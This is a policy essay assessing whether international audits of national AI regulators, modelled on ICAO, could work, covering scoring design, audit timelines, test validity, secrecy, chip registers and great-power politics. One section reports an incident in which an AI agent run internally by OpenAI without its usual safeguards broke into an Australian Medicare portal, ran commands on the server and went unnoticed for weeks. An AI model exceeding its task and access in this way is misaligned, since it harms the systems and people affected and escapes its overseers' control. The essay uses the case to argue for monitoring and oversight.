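The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report is the nearest thing to an existing comparison. It uses public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks as of 31 August 2026. Researchers from two Beijing institutions led the team with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the proposal for an International AI Organization.

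The report has 22 indicators, covering subjects such as laws, safety testing and incident reporting. For each one, researchers answer several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all, and place the country in one of five tiers, from S (the best) down to A, B, C and D. A country in either of the top two tiers has "relatively stable arrangements":

| Indicator | Share of countries in tiers S or A |
|---|---|
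| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth |

The results resemble those in aviation, where states also do better at making rules than at supervising companies. But the assessors did not visit regulators, interview their staff or read their files. Their "no" answers meant only that they had found no evidence in the sources they searched.

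A country's tier also shows little about its licensing. One question is whether a country requires "approval, licensing or filing" before deployment, so a country where developers only submit a form gets the same answer as one where officials can refuse permission. A country with a strict licensing law and the power to suspend licences is placed in tier C for control over deployment if it has not yet needed to suspend one and its companies publish nothing about their access controls or safety tests. A country without licensing can reach tier A if it requires safety measures, has used its power to suspend a product, and has companies that publish their test records.

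The report is meant to describe a whole country's readiness, including the work of companies and researchers, so an audit of a regulator would have to separate the regulator's work from theirs. The report excludes military AI, and none of its 130 questions concerns protecting model weights from theft. It does not give countries overall scores or rank them.

### Eight questions for an AI regulator

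ICAO's eight critical elements could be adapted to AI without much difficulty. The table gives one sample question for each. A real audit would need many more questions and a shared standard, which does not yet exist.

| Element | Sample question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | Does the law forbid the release of a model above the threshold without a licence, and let the authority suspend a licence immediately? | The statute, and any court rulings that limit it |
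| Operating regulations | Do binding rules specify which models need a licence and which tests they must pass? | The rules, with the date of the last update |
| State system | Could the authority refuse a licence to the country's largest developer? | Its budget and staffing, the rules for dismissing its head, and records of ministers' contacts about applications |
| Qualified personnel | Can its staff run and interpret tests for dangerous capabilities? | Qualifications, training records, and a test that staff run while the auditors watch |
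| Guidance and tools | Do staff have written test procedures and secure access to the models? | The procedures, access agreements with developers, and computer logs |
| Licensing | Did the authority complete its tests before granting each licence? | A sample of licence files with dated results, including any refusals |
| Surveillance | Does the authority keep checking developers' security and the models they update? | Inspection schedules and reports, and records from data centres |
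| Resolution of safety issues | Do developers fix faults by the authority's deadlines? | A log of faults, deadlines, repairs and penalties |

The auditors would not need a copy of any model to answer these questions. They would need to see some sensitive files, but could read them at the authority's offices and leave them there.

The question about the largest developer would be the hardest to answer from documents. An authority that has never refused a licence may have had only good applicants, or it may be afraid to refuse one. Auditors could look for smaller signs of independence, such as applications the authority delayed or conditions it imposed against a developer's wishes.

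Data centre records would be especially useful for surveillance, because they do not come from the developers. For example, data centres might have reported 12 training runs above the threshold last year, while the authority's register contains only nine licensed models. The other three may be failed experiments, or unlicensed models unknown to the authority. If nobody at the authority has compared the two lists, the auditors would record a finding, even if all three runs were failed experiments.

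If auditors asked the US federal government these questions today, the answers would reverse the usual pattern. The government would fail on primary legislation, because no statute requires a licence. On licensing, it could at least show that it had delayed a model's broad release while reviewing the model.

### A score of 90% with the weights unprotected

Consider a hypothetical audit with 40 questions, all of equal weight. A state satisfies 36 of them, so under ICAO's formula it scores:

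36 ÷ 40 × 100 = 90%

Three of the four failures are minor: an incomplete training record, an out-of-date manual and a late annual report. In the fourth, the authority licensed a developer without checking its security. The developer keeps the weights of a very capable model on a system that many employees and contractors can access, and the model could seriously help someone planning a cyberattack.

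Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief who copied the weights could use the model without the resources to train one. The thief could also remove its safeguards. An authority can ground an unsafe aircraft, but suspending the developer's licence after a theft would not recover the copy.

The score treats this failure like a late report. Each question is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the state could improve its score most by leaving the dangerous problem alone:

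| | Score | Are the weights protected? |
|---|---|---|
| At the audit | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | No |
| After the state fixes the three minor failures | 39 ÷ 40 = 97.5% | No |
| After the state fixes only the security failure | 37 ÷ 40 = 92.5% | Yes |

Giving the security question more weight would only partly help. If it counted ten times as much as each of the others, the state would get 36 of 49 points, or about 73%. A state that protected its model weights but failed 13 ordinary questions would also get 36 points, even though only the first state had left a dangerous model open to theft.

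A separate warning, modelled on ICAO's significant safety concern, would avoid this. The organization would issue one when a developer was already operating under a defective licence and this created an immediate risk of serious harm. In the hypothetical case, the warning could work as follows:

1. The auditors tell the authority about the problem the same day, without waiting for the draft report.
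2. The authority has ten days to make the developer secure the weights. If the developer cannot do so in time, the authority suspends its licence and has it disconnect the system that holds them.
3. If the authority does not act, the organization warns the other certified states, which can stop exporting chips to the country or refuse its AI products.
4. The organization withdraws the warning only after its auditors have checked the new security arrangements.

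The state would keep its score of 90%, which describes the rest of its work reasonably well. But it should not be able to keep or renew its certificate while the warning was open, however high the score. The Basel Committee similarly discourages an overall grade more than one notch above that of the worst component.

The organization would also have to decide when to tell the public about the problems it finds. ICAO publishes its safety concerns but restricts access to its security concerns, and weak protection of model weights is much more like a security concern. If the organization named the state before the developer had secured the model, thieves would learn where to look.

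## Would such audits work for AI?

A separate warning for dangerous faults would fix the worst defect of ICAO's score, but an audit might still fail for AI, partly because AI changes much faster than aviation and governments guard its secrets more closely.

### Slow audits and fast models

ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, covering 35 states because it audited Djibouti twice. At that rate of about twelve a year, it would need 16 years to audit all 193 members once. The IMO's first compulsory cycle ran from February 2016 to June 2026.

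METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or 3.33, such doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow a great deal during the ordinary stages of an audit:

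| Stage | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| An IMO member writes its corrective action plan | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| The Basel Committee assesses a jurisdiction | About a year | 10 times |
| The IMO gives notice of an audit | 18 months | 32 times |
| A country completes its FATF roadmap | 3 years | About 1,000 times |

The last figure mostly shows how risky it is to extend the trend that far. Equal multiples are also not equal gains in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than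 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons were less certain.

A regulator's tests could easily go out of date in the 18 months between an auditor announcing a visit and arriving to look at them, even though a model with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as dangerous.

An AI programme could visit the important states much more often than ICAO does, because few states host frontier developers. If six states did, the programme could visit each one every six months by doing twelve audits a year. States with large data centres would also need audits. Trager and colleagues expect the knowledge needed to build advanced systems to keep spreading, which would increase the number of states to audit.

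An AI audit organization could also act between visits, as ICAO does. ICAO handled mandatory requests for information to Egypt in April 2023 and Rwanda in August 2024 in three days each, although its request to Russia took nearly ten weeks. Its routine monitoring is weaker because it relies on unchecked data from states. An AI programme that monitored the same way would get frequent updates, but they would be unchecked reports from the regulators it was meant to audit.

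Auditors would have to check whether the regulator keeps up with new models, for instance by comparing the date of its newest tests with the date of the newest model it licensed, but they would not have to keep up with the models themselves. The speed of AI development is therefore a good argument against copying the IMO's timetable, but a much weaker one against auditing AI regulators at all.

### Rare disasters

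An average score is suited to measuring a regulator's many small mistakes, but the main worry with frontier AI is a single severe failure, which might never happen.

A clean record would give auditors little evidence of whether a regulator was careful. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year under a careless regulator and 0.5% under a careful one. The careless regulator would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.95¹⁰), compared with 95% for the careful one.

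However, an AI regulator's licensing decisions would be easier to check because there are so few frontier models. Auditors can review only a few of an aviation authority's design approvals, but an AI regulator might license a dozen frontier models a year, and a team could read every file in two weeks. If the regulator had skipped a test or ignored a bad result, the team would have a good chance of finding it.

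Auditors could also test how the authority handles an emergency. They might give the duty officer a fictional report late on a Friday that someone is copying a model's weights, and time how long the report takes to reach an official who can suspend the licence. This could expose delays that auditors would miss if they only read the authority's written procedures.

Auditors would probably miss an honest mistake, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. If a regulator ran the right tests and kept good records but misunderstood the results, its file would look much like that of a regulator that had understood them. State audits could reduce the risk of a disaster caused by neglect, but would do much less to prevent one caused by an error of judgment.

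### Tests that cannot certify safety

Auditors can only check a requirement if it is clear enough to tell whether a regulator has met it, and researchers disagree even about which models to regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The World Internet Conference instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold, which suits a survey but would leave an auditor with nothing to measure.

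Researchers also disagree about how often to revise the threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed calls for a meeting at least once a year, while others call for revisions as often as every couple of months. Parliaments could not pass a new law each time, so national laws would have to refer to the organization's current figure. Some governments would resist this because it would let an international body change the scope of their law.

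The tests are a harder problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot currently give confident assurance that a system is safe.

The meaning of a test result can also be unclear. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may or may not be able to. Suppose one national regulator refuses a model a licence because it scores highly on a written biology test. Another grants the same model a licence after finding that it hardly helps volunteers without scientific training with laboratory tasks. Without an agreed test, an auditor could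 not record a finding against either regulator.

AI licensing could put the burden of proof on developers, as the FATF puts it on countries. Some proposals in the review would require "affirmative evidence of safety" before a developer could proceed. This would protect the public better if regulators applied it strictly, but someone would still have to decide what counts as evidence.

A programme could start with the parts of regulation that are easier to specify. ICAO also started with only part of its standards. Auditors could already check whether an authority has the power to suspend a licence, whether it inspects the security of model weights and whether developers must report incidents by a deadline. Until the science improved, they could describe a regulator's tests without grading them.

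People might misread the certificate. A state could earn it for good reporting and security rules, and its developers might then advertise their models as internationally certified. The organization could reduce this risk by stating on the certificate that nobody has established that the models are safe, though governments that had worked hard to earn it would probably want more favorable wording.

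### Secrets and rivals

The fear that rivals would use audits to learn secrets has some basis. Trager and colleagues write that researchers believe some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to discover nuclear secrets. To guard against this, they propose leaving model examinations to the home regulator.

This would work well for most of an audit, since budgets and staff training records contain few secrets about AI. But the licence files would contain test results and descriptions of security measures.

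The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider information from national intelligence services. Staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements, only a few could see the material, and governments could brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that these precautions led governments to share more.

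They think similar rules would help with AI but would not fully solve the problem. For example, a developer might find a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The organization would need to know this to set a sensible threshold, but rivals could benefit just from learning that such a method existed. The developer's government might prefer to recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, and other governments would then have to decide whether to believe it.

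METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a small-scale example of confidential review. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and could redact it from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

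Outsiders can review sensitive evidence without publishing it, but readers then have to trust the reviewers' judgment. That trust matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A company can choose an evaluator it trusts, but an audit report on the American regulator would also have to convince China, and vice versa, without the other country seeing the evidence.

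Secrecy is therefore a manageable problem for an audit of laws, staff and procedures, but a serious one when other governments want to know whether the regulator was right about a particular model.

### The Medicare breach

Auditors who examine a regulator will learn, at best, what the regulator knows. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how little that might be. An AI agent (a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself) broke into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

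| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
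| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read some program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had handled its response.

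An international audit of the American regulator, had there been one, would almost certainly not have revealed the breach in June or July. OpenAI seems to have found it only later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the regulator would have had no record of it for an auditor to read.

A reporting rule could have shortened the delay. If US law had required OpenAI to report such incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to Services Australia. That would still have been 57 days after the breach. To avoid this remaining delay, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agent was doing at the time, so a regulator would need to require live monitoring of agents and check that it works. Auditors could find out whether the regulator does both.

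The breach also shows that requiring a licence only for release would be too late, because the agent was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. The law would have to cover models while developers are still training and testing them.

The warning also travelled slowly inside Australia. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took another week to reach senior officials. Auditors could easily have checked beforehand whether Australia had a contact point, monitored at night, for foreign AI developers and regulators. The World Internet Conference lists sharing risk information across borders among the most evident gaps in countries' preparations.

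### Inspectors and chip registers

International inspectors could look for hidden activity directly. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with the state's records, so they do not depend only on what a national regulator has noticed. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would create a similar system for AI. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and of developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

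Inspectors with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the Medicare breach sooner, though they would have had to search the same billions of runs. Such inspectors would also see far more of a developer's secrets than auditors of a regulator would.

The nuclear comparison is also less encouraging than it looks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect every country except the United States and China, which would defeat most of the purpose. Theft would also be harder to detect, because inspectors can find that uranium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

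AI chips are more like uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring an international register of AI computing hardware and its owners, with a unique number for each item. The organization could then compare chip sales with the data centres that a national regulator knows about.

Suppose chipmakers report that they have shipped 100,000 advanced chips to a country, but its licensed data centres account for only 88,000. If each of the missing 12,000 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in about 24 days. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips in a warehouse or in many small data centres. But the organization would know to ask where the missing chips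 were, and could check whether the regulator had already asked.

Chip tracking would not show what the chips were computing. It would also miss smuggled chips that never entered the register, and would become less useful as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. The three methods are better at finding different things:

| | State audit | Direct inspection | Chip tracking |
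|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The regulator's laws, staff and files | Developers' models, logs and security | Sales, locations and owners of chips |
| Could reveal | A regulator that does not check developers or act on faults | A fault that a developer overlooked or hid | A large data centre that nobody has declared |
| Would probably miss | Whatever the regulator does not know | Models at undeclared sites | A stolen copy of a model |
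| Secrets exposed | Few | Many | Few |

Combining state audits, chip tracking and inspections would work better than using any one of them alone. Chip tracking could show auditors what a regulator had missed, and a few inspections could show whether its reports on developers were accurate. However, each addition would make the agreement more intrusive and harder to negotiate. The leading states may at first accept no more than state audits and a chip register.

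### The states that matter most

A poor audit result hurts a state only if other states can restrict trade with it without seriously harming themselves. The United States and China develop many of the most capable models, and they are also two of the markets whose loss would most harm other countries. If the American regulator lost its certificate, a European government would probably ignore the decision rather than deprive its own hospitals, banks and software companies of American models.

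Supporters of the scheme can reply that the large states also depend on others. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, but need factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands to make them. American developers also earn money from foreign customers. If certified states acted together, they could make it hard even for the United States to stay outside.

This dependence is difficult to use as leverage. Taiwan relies on American military support, so it is unlikely to withhold chips from the United States over a poor audit result. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a threat to cut them off would have little force. Even if China earned a certificate, the United States could still refuse to sell to it. To give China a reason to take part, the United States would have to offer some access in return for a good result, which would be a large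 change of policy.

The two powers might instead accept audits so that each could have the other audited. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have common interests in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous capabilities away from smaller groups. Neither government would benefit if criminals stole the weights of the other's best model, so audits might begin with the security of model weights. As a modest precedent, ICAO audited China's aviation authority in April 2024 and the American one in July, for about two weeks each, when the two countries were on poor terms. Aviation regulators have much less to hide, though, and neither country fears that safer airlines will give the other a decisive advantage.

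A group of friendly states could start audits without their rivals. Its members would share information more readily and could agree on standards sooner. But outsiders would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate, and if China stayed out, members would learn nothing from the audits about much of the world's frontier AI.

Governments may also develop frontier models themselves. The proposal excludes military and intelligence projects, so the national regulator would not license them and auditors would have no licensing files to check. A government could take over a company's most dangerous project, move it to a military laboratory and still get a perfect audit score. A chip register might show that 50,000 chips had left civilian data centres, but not what the government was doing with them. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the regulator might be doing its job perfectly.

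### What would be left for an audit to do?

An international audit could, by itself, establish whether a state has a licensing authority with the powers, staff and independence to refuse a developer. This would help governments decide whether to admit foreign AI products, and help new regulators learn what they lack. Such audits would not require a technical breakthrough, but states would first have to agree on a standard.

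Auditors could not vouch for the facts in the national authority's files without direct verification. Only an independent count of chips could show that the authority's list of data centres was complete, and only someone with access to a developer's systems could confirm that the weights were as secure as the developer had reported. Audits of the authority would still matter alongside these checks, because an inspector who finds a security flaw needs an authority that will order the developer to fix it.

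Even a combined system could not certify that a model is safe while safety tests remain as unreliable as they are now. It could not recover stolen weights, and it would have no authority over military projects that governments had kept out of the agreement. It also could not make the United States or China accept an audit that either was determined to refuse.
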